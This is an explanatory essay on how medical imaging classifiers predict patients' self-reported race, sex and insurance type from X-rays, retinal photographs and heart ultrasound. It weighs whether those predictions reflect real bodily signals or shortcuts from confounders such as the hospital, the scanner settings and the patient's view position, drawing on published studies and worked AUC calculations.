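# When AI Predicts What People Cannot See: Discovery or Shortcut?

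## Predictions that people cannot check by looking

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for a label, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray. For most labels that matter in a hospital, a doctor can look at the same picture and agree or disagree. But some classifiers predict things that trained people cannot read from the picture. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. They scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, and scored 0.97 on the same scale.

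Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell race from an X-ray, and Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that retina specialists cannot readily tell sex from a retina. When an AI predicts either one, it might have discovered something about the body, or it might be picking up on the scanner, the hospital or how the data was gathered. People cannot tell which by looking at the pictures.

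### How a classifier picks up cues that nobody named

In older methods, a programmer had to specify the features a program should measure, such as the width of a blood vessel. A neural network learns which patterns to use from labeled examples. Poplin and colleagues describe theirs as a long sequence of arithmetic operations on pixel values, with 22 million adjustable numbers that start out random. The training procedure passes an image through the network, compares the output with the known label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error on that image. It repeats this for each image in the training set, which in this case had about 1.8 million images from 284,335 patients. The labels give each patient's sex but not how men's and women's retinas differ, so the network can use any pattern that helps reproduce the label.

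*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would have worked just as well on the training data, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data indicates that shape was the rule the researchers intended. An ordinary test set cannot show which rule the network learned, because it is a random sample of the same collection and contains the same coincidences.

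A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the kind of evidence the task calls for. Some shortcuts are easy to see once someone points them out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) mentions surgeons' pen marks in skin images and chest drains in X-rays. The harder cases involve an invisible cue, which is a pattern in the input that predicts a label but that trained people cannot see or use. An invisible cue may be a shortcut or good evidence.

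Whether a model has made a discovery or taken a shortcut depends largely on how the cue got into the image. Suppose that sex affects the width of retinal vessels and that the width is visible in the image. Vessel width is then a mediator, a factor through which the attribute changes the image, and a model that relies on it is using an effect of sex on the body. A confounder is a factor tied to both the attribute and the image, so a model can use it to predict the attribute without detecting any of the attribute's own effects. The hospital is the standard example. Patients of one group may go to one hospital more often, and that hospital's images may look slightly different for reasons unrelated to the patients.

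The difference in look is usually an acquisition artefact, a trace that the machine, its settings, the patient's position or later processing leaves in the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists the site, the device, its vendor and the scanning protocol among the attributes that can reveal a mismatch between datasets. A confounder and an artefact often act together, as when the hospital links the image to the label and the artefact lets a network recognise the hospital.

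### Four questions that look like one

A headline such as "AI can tell your race from an X-ray" invites a reader to answer four questions at once:

- Is the information in the input?
- What carries it?
- Does a model built for another task use it?
- Is using it legitimate for that task?

A high score on images that the model was not trained on shows that the images contain predictive information, at least in that collection. It does not show what that information is, since a model could get the same score by using a blood vessel or a scanner setting. A low score is less conclusive, because a larger network or more training images might have found the cue.

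A model built for another task may encode the information without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide a classifier into a backbone, which turns the image into numerical features, and a final prediction layer, which computes a weighted sum of them. A model encodes an attribute if someone can read it from the features, but uses the attribute only if the model's answers depend on it. They illustrate this with points that differ in colour and shape. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape may both need the same two features, weighted differently. Features built for one task then work perfectly well for the other, even though a point's colour gives no information about its shape.

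Encoding is very common. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that simple linear readouts from the features of RAD-DINO, a general-purpose model for chest X-rays, recover sex, age and race with scores of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.78 on one large public dataset. If nearly every capable model encodes such things, encoding alone is poor evidence that a particular diagnosis depends on them. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues demonstrate this directly in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They trained many models to find fluid around the lungs while varying how strongly the features encoded age. They could recover age about equally well from some of these models, to within roughly nine years. Among those, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age when sick and healthy patients in the training data had similar ages, and by 47%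 when the data had an artificial age gap.

Whether a model can legitimately rely on sex or skin tone is at least partly a non-technical question. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignores these attributes may diagnose worse on average. But relying on them can amplify errors for a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned patient with melanoma. How to weigh those patients against the average is a decision about what the model is for.

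Researchers also disagree on the standard for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed the grounds that researchers gave in 287 machine-learning papers. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 4% of the papers used that ground. The more common grounds were that the correlation fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not one that a human would use (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one ground. A correlation can be spurious on one of these grounds but not on another. Bell and Wang give the example of the night's brightness, which predicts the tide because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, but the prediction is stable and useful.

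Judging a cue by human practice is the criterion that causes problems when people cannot see the cue. It rules out every such cue by definition, whether the cue is a real sign of disease or a trace left by the scanner. It also conflicts with the purpose of many medical systems, which is to do better than doctors.

### Two hospitals

A small worked example shows how a model can get a respectable AUC without detecting anything in the body. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the scale used above, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the label than to a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half.

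Take two hospitals of equal size. In hospital A, 80% of patients belong to some group; in hospital B, 20% do. Over both hospitals together, members and non-members are equally numerous. Now suppose that a model can recognise the hospital from the image and nothing else, so it gives every patient from A a score of 1 and every patient from B a score of 0. Of all the members, 80% are in A. Of all the non-members, 20% are. A random pair of one member and one non-member therefore falls into one of four cases:

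| Member from | Non-member from | Share of pairs | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ½ | 0.08 |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ½ | 0.08 |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a pooled AUC of 0.80. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. When hospitals mirror each other in this way, the pooled AUC equals the larger share, so a 95–5 split would give an AUC of 0.95 to a model that distinguishes patients only by hospital. Someone could use the images to guess group membership better than chance, but only because the images reveal the hospital.

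*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case, with pneumonia as the label. In its data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were labeled positive, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 pooled, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. At a third institution, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. This was better than its score within either training hospital, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is not by itself evidence that the network performs worse at new hospitals.

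They then manipulated the confounder directly by drawing sets of 20,000 patients from the same two sources, keeping pneumonia at 5% overall and varying only the rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had just 39 positive images, so its AUCs have wide margins of error, but a rise in the pooled AUC and a fall in Indiana's is what one would expect if the network had learned to rely on which hospital an image came from.

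External validation means testing a trained model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. It would catch the model in the toy example, which would have an AUC of 0.50 at a new hospital if it gave every patient there the same score. In heart ultrasound, predictions of age and sex held up across institutions while predictions of race did not hold up well, according to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. But external validation catches only cues that don't carry over to other institutions. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model that detects the drain can pass at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients.

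Restricting the data to one hospital does not remove every confounder either. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia, just as it could use the hospital when the data came from two hospitals.

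### Why asking an expert does not settle it

The usual remedy, which sometimes works, is to find out what the model relies on and ask a specialist whether it makes sense. Zech and colleagues drew heatmaps of the regions that most influenced their hospital-recognising network, and some highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. A radiologist can see the token and already knows that it has no bearing on pneumonia.

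The same heatmaps also show the limits of this remedy. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left most of the cue in place. Zech and colleagues suspect small differences in acquisition, processing or file compression, but that is a guess, and those squares contain no object for a radiologist to approve or reject. Even visible differences can go unnoticed. The emergency-department images were stored with black and white inverted, and the team realised this only when they later reviewed the images by hand.

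Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods can detect shortcuts by planting the cues. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and kept the models that relied on the cue, meaning that adding it to a new image made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time. They then applied three families of explanation method, including saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affect a model's output. When the researchers knew which cue to look for and it was visible, saliency maps could confirm it, though the maps did worse on the blur. When the cue was unknown and only images without it were available, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish models that relied on the cue from models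 that did not. Saliency maps also falsely flagged models that did not rely on it.

In a companion study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. No explanation method helped participants who had not been warned that cues might have been planted. Only one method helped those who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible. The task was not radiology and about half the participants had never trained a model, so the study is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do. "Domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious," Adebayo and colleagues write, but even an expert can judge a signal only after someone has identified it.

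If nobody can name the feature a network uses, an expert can only judge whether the prediction or the highlighted region sounds plausible, and may reject a real signal or accept a false one. Before 2017, an ophthalmologist would have had good reason to dismiss the idea that a retina reveals sex, but that dismissal would not have been evidence against it. Conversely, a network might be responding to how brightly a particular camera lights the optic nerve, yet a heatmap centred there would look reassuringly anatomical.

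Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar anecdote from animal research. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The equivalent test for an X-ray or a retinal image is to hold the hospital, the camera or the patient's age fixed and measure how accurate the predictions remain.

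## Self-reported race from chest X-rays and heart ultrasound

Researchers have tested many explanations for how AI can predict race from X-rays, and none comes close to accounting for it. Gichoya and colleagues, who did most of this testing, define race as a social, political and legal category. Their labels record the race each patient reported, so a label may not correspond to any one thing in the body.

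Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images in total. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, contributed 53,073 patients. CheXpert, from Stanford, contributed 65,400, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta contributed 90,518. Black patients made up 17% of the patients in Boston, 5% at Stanford and 47% at Emory. The team left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that category in different ways. It also left out groups with very few patients, such as Native Americans.

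The networks classified each X-ray as coming from an Asian, Black or White patient. The AUC for a group measures how well the networks' scores separate that group from the other two. The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. The lowest was for Asian patients at Emory, who made up under 4% of the patients there.

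On other kinds of images, the networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White patients. A network trained on chest CT scans from about 400 people in a lung-screening trial had an AUC of 0.96 on other people from the trial, 0.90 on patients at Stanford and 0.87 on patients at Emory. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and 0.91 for neck X-rays. Radiologists do no better than chance on this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

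### The explanations they tested

If a network recognises race through body build, body build alone should predict race about as well as the X-ray does. Gichoya and colleagues tested each proxy they could find in the records this way, training simple models on the proxy without the image.

| Information given to the model | Collection | AUC for race | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Stanford | 0.55 | 0.98 |
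| Disease labels | Boston | 0.54–0.61 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | Stanford | 0.52–0.57 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

They also held proxies for race fixed. Within each of four body-mass index bands, the networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Among Boston X-rays with no abnormal finding, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.95, which counts against the National Cancer Institute workshop's suggestion that the networks might be responding to disease severity and general health.

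Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, why they checked age. If discrimination wears down people's health over a lifetime and the networks detect the damage, race should be easier to predict in older patients. They did not find this pattern. For Black patients in Boston, the AUC was 0.91 between the ages of 20 and 40 and 0.93 above 80, with no steady rise in between.

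Bone density could have explained the predictions, since Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients. To test this, the team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, which removes most of the contrast within bone, and trained new networks on the altered images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and about 0.94 at Stanford. The team acknowledges that some bone may have remained visible. Networks trained on images from a single machine model or a single hospital site also predicted race well.

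One network does not fit this pattern. The team trained it on Boston X-rays with diseases distributed equally across the racial groups, and its AUC was 0.75. The paper's main text lists this number without discussing it. Matching patients usually means discarding many of them, and a network trained on fewer images tends to do worse, so the drop may have nothing to do with disease. But the drop is much larger than in any other confounder test on the chest X-rays, and it deserves a follow-up that compares this network with one trained on a random set of the same size.

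### Filters, tiny images and missing regions

After failing to find a proxy, Gichoya and colleagues tried to find where in the image the information about race was. They first separated coarse patterns from fine ones using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole chest to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, leaving a blurred image, while a high-pass filter keeps the rapid ones, leaving edges and grain. The team trained a new network on the filtered images for each filter setting.

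Neither filter removed the information about race. With the low-pass filter, performance fell substantially only when the blur was severe. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high even on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In the preprint, a network given only a narrow band of fine detail had an AUC of 0.75 for White patients, and one given everything except a wide band of middle frequencies had an AUC of 0.82.

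Shrinking the images had a more gradual effect. The AUCs were at least 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, 0.90 to 0.92 at 80 × 80, and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 result is about what the Emory models achieved from age, sex, disease and body build, and sixteen grey squares can still show roughly how large a patient is and how bright the exposure was.

The team then divided the Boston X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Blanking out any one square before training left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91, so no single square was necessary. Training on one square alone gave these results:

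| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole. That description is generous, because a network of the same design scored 0.94 on whole images, and scores for the top row of squares are somewhat lower and those for the bottom row far lower. Still, the three top squares have about equal scores, which rules out a label or metal marker in one corner as the main cue.

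The lungs contributed less to the prediction than the rest of the image. A network trained on whole X-rays had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 when the team showed it only the lungs, and 0.85 to 0.87 when they showed it everything except the lungs. Part of both drops may be due to the network never having trained on images with regions removed. Five radiologists also examined saliency maps and found no structure that the maps consistently highlighted.

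If a new network can learn race from a filtered image, then the filtered image contains information about race, but the original network may have relied on something else. The cue that survives the low-pass filter may also differ from the one that survives the high-pass filter. A cue spread across the whole image could come from the patient, such as a difference in how much fat or muscle covers the chest, but it could also come from a difference in exposure or image-processing software. The degradation tests make a small local mark unlikely as the main cue, but they do little to show whether the cue comes from the patient's body or from how the image was produced.

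### How far the tests rule out proxies

According to the published abstract, the detection of race is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that no proxy, as it appears in the hospital records, explains most of the result.

The form of the data matters because records describe build and disease only crudely. Body-mass index reduces build to one number, although two people with the same index can have very different shoulders, chests and distributions of fat, all of which an X-ray shows. Fourteen yes-or-no disease labels omit a disease's severity and location. A network given the X-rays could therefore extract much more information about race from build or disease than a model trained on the records can.

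Weak cues can also add up. Suppose that each cue is a measurement with the same bell-shaped spread in both groups and a slightly higher average in one of them, and that the cues are independent of one another within each group. If each cue alone has an AUC of *a*, the number of cues needed to reach 0.95 is

(*z*(0.95) / *z*(*a*))²,

where *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. For cues with an AUC of 0.55, like body-mass index, the answer is about 170. For cues with an AUC of 0.65, as good as all the Emory records together, it is about 18. Real cues overlap, so the true numbers would be higher. But a network with millions of adjustable numbers can combine a great many cues, and a list of proxies that each fail alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Gichoya and colleagues allow for this in their discussion, where they say that a combination of features could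 be partly responsible.

They also argue that the networks did not rely on one hospital's way of taking images, because the networks passed external validation. But all three chest X-ray collections come from American academic hospitals, which may share practices. If these hospitals tend to X-ray one racial group more often in bed or in the emergency department, a network could learn this pattern in Boston and use it in Atlanta.

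The paper replies that all patients in the Boston and Stanford collections went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". The preprint made the same statement without "presumably". Training on images from one model of X-ray machine or one site tests part of this assumption, but it doesn't account for the patient's position, the exposure settings or the reason for the X-ray. Race could easily be associated with differences within one hospital, like those between Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency X-rays.

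Gichoya and colleagues cite one conflicting result, from a study by Jabbour and colleagues. Its network predicted race from the X-rays of 1,296 patients with an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest the AUC may be low because the study trained its network mainly on the Boston and Stanford images and adjusted only the final layers on its own patients. With so few patients, the estimate was also imprecise (range 0.54 to 0.79), but even the top of that range is well below 0.91.

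### Grey levels, view position and tubes

Later studies looked for the missing cue in how the images were made. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of 298,827 frontal X-rays, from three academic centres and the Boston collection, to the percentage of its pixels in each shade of grey. These percentages contain no information about shapes or positions. From them alone, a small neural network predicted race with an AUC of 0.69, and a method that combines many decision trees reached 0.77.

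The full distribution of brightness is quite informative, but cruder measures of it can mislead. Gichoya and colleagues had tried average pixel thresholds for different tissues and got an AUC of 0.50, which would suggest that brightness is irrelevant. By the calculation above, five independent cues as good as these grey-level counts would be enough for an AUC of 0.95.

The counts are harder to interpret because a pixel's shade depends on the tube voltage, exposure and processing software as well as how much tissue the beam passed through. Burns and colleagues stratified their analysis by scanner model, exposure, voltage, body-mass index, age and sex to study the influence of each. But the two overall scores could result from differences between bodies, differences between settings, or settings that technicians adjust to suit each patient's body. In that last case, the patient's build partly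 causes the acquisition artefact, which makes it harder to distinguish a mediator from a confounder.

View position is a more specific candidate. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that technical factors such as the view are major contributors to race detection, citing a 2024 study by William Lotter. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters from the back. For patients too ill to stand, a technician often brings a portable machine to the bed and takes the X-ray from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often than others, the view helps predict race.

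That finding directly weakens the assumption that a hospital's imaging process is independent of race. It does not show how much of the AUC would remain if the view and all other settings were the same for everyone. A "major contributor" can still leave much of the AUC unexplained, and the strong results within single sites and on badly degraded images suggest that this one does.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim about acquisition in *RadDiff*, which presents an AI system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The system proposes differences based on 20 images from each set, then ranks them by how much better they match one full set than the other. Its top answer scored 47% on 57 pairs of image sets where radiologists had confirmed the true difference.

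Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict race, using 15,000 X-rays divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time. They selected the images that it classified as White or as Asian with more than 95% confidence and had RadDiff compare the two sets. The White set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs, with their tips near the heart, and more breathing tubes at a particular height in the windpipe. In the Asian set, RadDiff mostly found normal lungs, and seven of the top ten differences were statements that something looked normal.

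Shen and colleagues conclude that models distinguish racial groups through acquisition-related confounders rather than anatomy. But RadDiff describes how the two sets of images differ, and the classifier may have used none of those differences. If White patients in the collection have more ports, any accurate method of identifying White patients will select a set with more ports, even if it uses recorded race instead of the images. Testing whether the classifier uses the ports would require erasing them from some images or adding them to others and checking whether its predictions change.

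There are other reasons for doubt. The list for the White set also includes large hiatal hernias and over-inflated lungs, which are features of the body. The comparison did not cover Black patients, for whom Gichoya and colleagues report most of their confounder tests. One of the 14 disease labels in those tests recorded whether the X-ray showed a support device, yet all 14 together predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. This makes devices unlikely to be the main cue, but they could still be one of many, because the label does not record their type or position.

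### Heart ultrasound and an adjustable confounder

The clearest demonstration of what a confounder can do comes from heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Grant Duffy, Shoa Clarke and colleagues trained networks on ultrasound videos. They trained their main network on 99,909 videos from Stanford, each of a different patient, and tested it on other Stanford patients and on patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

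| Prediction | AUC at Stanford | AUC at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Black or not | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Race was much harder to predict from heart ultrasound than from chest X-rays, even before the change of hospital. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart did even worse, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60.

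Duffy and colleagues then created confounding on purpose. They built training sets of equal size and varied the link between race and sex. In the balanced set, half of the White patients and half of the non-White patients were men. In a set with 80% bias, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the non-White patients were women. At 100% bias, all White patients were men and all non-White patients were women. They did the same with age, splitting patients at 65. As the bias grew, the AUC for predicting race rose from as low as 0.53 to as high as 0.85.

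This is very nearly what one would expect from a network that detects no racial difference at all. Call the bias *b*, and let *A* be the AUC with which the network distinguishes men from women. If it ranks patients by how male their hearts look and by nothing else, its AUC for race is

0.5 + (2*b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5).

When *A* is 0.85, the formula gives 0.50 in the balanced set, 0.71 at 80% bias and 0.85 at 100%. This is the two-hospital example with sex in place of the hospital and an imperfect detector. The formula assumes that the test patients have the same imbalance as the training patients. The paper describes the bias as a property of the training data, but a sex detector could reach an AUC of 0.85 only if the test patients were imbalanced too.

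Duffy and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, predicting sex and age while varying the racial balance. The AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. Heart ultrasounds contain strong evidence of sex and age, so the network could predict them without relying on race. The videos offered little direct evidence of race, so to predict it the network used whatever was correlated with it.

The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high AUC for race, but sex mostly did not do so in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. Because this difference is so small, even a perfect sex detector would separate the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. Matching the sexes in the training set lowered the AUC for White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

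Illness is a more plausible explanation. At Cedars-Sinai, the records listed chronic kidney disease for 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients, and high blood pressure for 71% and 60%. Many such conditions change the heart in ways that ultrasound can show. A simple model given the patients' diagnoses, age and sex, but no video, separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the single-view networks trained at the same hospital. Differences in these characteristics could therefore explain nearly all of the networks' performance, though the similar results do not prove that the networks were detecting these illnesses.

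Chest X-rays differ in this respect, because models predicted race with an AUC of 0.65 from the records and more than 0.95 from the images. The X-ray data can also rule out confounding by sex, which Duffy and colleagues could use to create a high score. In the preprint's training data from Boston, 57% of the images of White patients and 42% of those of Black patients were of men, so a perfect sex detector would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.57. Networks that predicted race among only men or only women still had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95.

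Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tried a version of the imbalance experiment on chest X-rays. They trained a network on the Stanford collection in the ordinary way and varied only the mix of patients in the Boston test set. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, and at the other it was the reverse. The AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to about 0.87. When they varied age instead of sex, splitting patients at 40, it fell to about 0.85.

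Their results seem to contradict their conclusion that other features "may primarily be" what networks detect when they predict race, at least for sex and age. Sex is so easy to detect in X-rays that a network relying on it alone would go from an AUC near 1 at one extreme to one near 0 at the other. The actual fall of 0.06 means that sex has some influence but most of the performance comes from elsewhere. The abstract also gives a drop of about 0.07 for every 10% of imbalance, which would add up to 0.7 over the full range and is inconsistent with the figures for the two extremes.

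Differences in what the images show offer another clue. Duffy and colleagues cropped out everything beyond the ultrasound beam, leaving little besides the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes an experiment on heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. A classifier could tell Black from White participants, but explanation methods indicated that it relied mainly on regions outside the heart. After the researchers cropped the scans tightly around the heart, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

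Together with the weak results from the lungs alone, this points to the chest wall, shoulders and neck, or to something about the image as a whole. The pattern is only rough, because the studies used different patients and kinds of image. The regions outside the heart also show not just bone, muscle and fat, but how the patient was lying and how the scanner was set up.

### Insurance and ancestry

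Two other possible explanations involve a patient's social circumstances, which might leave traces in the body or affect where and how a hospital takes the X-ray. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict patients' type of health insurance, which in the United States is closely related to income. They used only X-rays that radiologists had judged normal. The AUC was about 0.70 in the Boston collection and 0.68 in the Stanford one. Based on a model that predicted insurance from age, race and sex labels, they consider it unlikely that these factors explain the result.

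Organs don't differ by insurance plan, so insurance is close to a negative control, a label that the image should not reveal. A network can still predict it, which suggests that X-rays contain traces of people's living conditions, the care they receive, or both. The argument that age, race and sex don't explain this prediction has the same weakness as before, because a label contains less information than the image. Insurance can explain only part of the race prediction, because a cue that predicts insurance with an AUC of 0.70 cannot, through insurance, predict race with an AUC of 0.98.

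Genetic ancestry is the possible explanation that would make the result a discovery about the body. People whose ancestors came from different parts of the world differ on average in some physical features, and a network might detect a combination of many small differences. Gichoya and colleagues caution that there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. This is true of most individual genes, but it doesn't rule out ancestry as the explanation, because small differences across many genes can add up.

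How closely genetic ancestry matches self-reported race depends on the population and on how finely one divides it. *A consensus-based classification workflow to determine genetically inferred ancestry* reports 95% agreement in 491 cancer patients. *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource* calls their alignment poor. In that resource, nearly all people who called themselves White had European ancestry, but those who called themselves Black had either African or mixed African-European ancestry, and other groups were more varied. Some participants who reported different races were as closely related as half-siblings.

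When patients' ancestry and self-reported race agree, a high AUC cannot show which one the network is detecting. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), a study of brain scans, asks whether a model that predicts race is predicting skin colour, ancestry or something else. Self-reported race is also associated with income, neighbourhood, illness and the hospital department where a patient has an X-ray, all of which vary among people with the same ancestry. A direct test would be to X-ray patients whose ancestry and self-reported race differ, using identical settings, and check which of the two the network's score matches.

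## Whether diagnostic models use the race information in an X-ray

The practical worry is that a patient's race might affect the answers of a network trained to find disease in X-rays, since hospitals have little reason to predict race itself. The most concerning error is underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, that patient would wait longer.

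Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks to predict "no finding", the label for an X-ray without disease, and counted how often the networks gave it to patients who had a disease. In the Boston collection, they made this error more often for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer model, which handles both images and text, had larger gaps between groups than board-certified radiologists did.

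If a network's error rates differ between racial groups, it may be using race. The rates can also differ because one group is younger, has subtler disease or has less accurate labels, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence.

### Reading race from a disease model

The standard test is a probe. Researchers train a network to detect disease, then freeze its backbone so that it always turns a given X-ray into the same features. They replace the final prediction layer with a new one, train only that layer to predict race, and compute its AUC on other patients. Gichoya and colleagues found that probes could predict race from the features of disease models, and concluded that such models were at risk of relying on race.

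A probe AUC of 0.5 is good evidence that the model does not use race information to diagnose disease. If the disease layer's scores tended to be higher for one racial group, the probe could copy that layer's weights and score above 0.5. A high AUC is much weaker evidence that the model does use race information, because features learned for one task can also be useful for an unrelated one. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

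They demonstrated the problem by probing four backbones of the same design on Stanford X-rays:

| What the backbone learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

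The backbone trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race to predict disease. The probe still predicted race as well from its features as from those of the disease models. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports a similar result for larger models: the AUC for race was 0.76 with DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary images, and 0.78 with the X-ray model RAD-DINO. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison to a network that has learned nothing about disease.

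Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but it detected disease only about as well as the network trained on disease alone. If race were very helpful for finding disease, ordinary disease training would probably extract more information about race.

### Matching patients before comparing errors

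Glocker and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it wrongly labeled 20% of all patients with a disease "no finding." Among Black patients with a disease, this error rate was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston.

They next resampled the test images, drawing some more than once and others not at all, until the racial groups had equal numbers of images and were similar in age and disease prevalence. The models stayed the same, but the rates for Black patients fell to 20% at Stanford and 21% in Boston. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the groups of patients in the test set.

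Differences in age and in the mix of diseases can produce this gap, but a difference in how common disease is cannot do so by itself, because the rate counts only patients who have a disease. Black patients at Stanford were about eight years younger on average than White patients. In the Boston test set, fluid around the lungs, which the network detected well, appeared in 38% of the abnormal images of White patients and 26% of those of Black patients. A model will classify sick patients as healthy more often in a group with fewer obvious abnormalities. This may explain the gap, but it doesn't make the missed diagnoses less harmful to patients.

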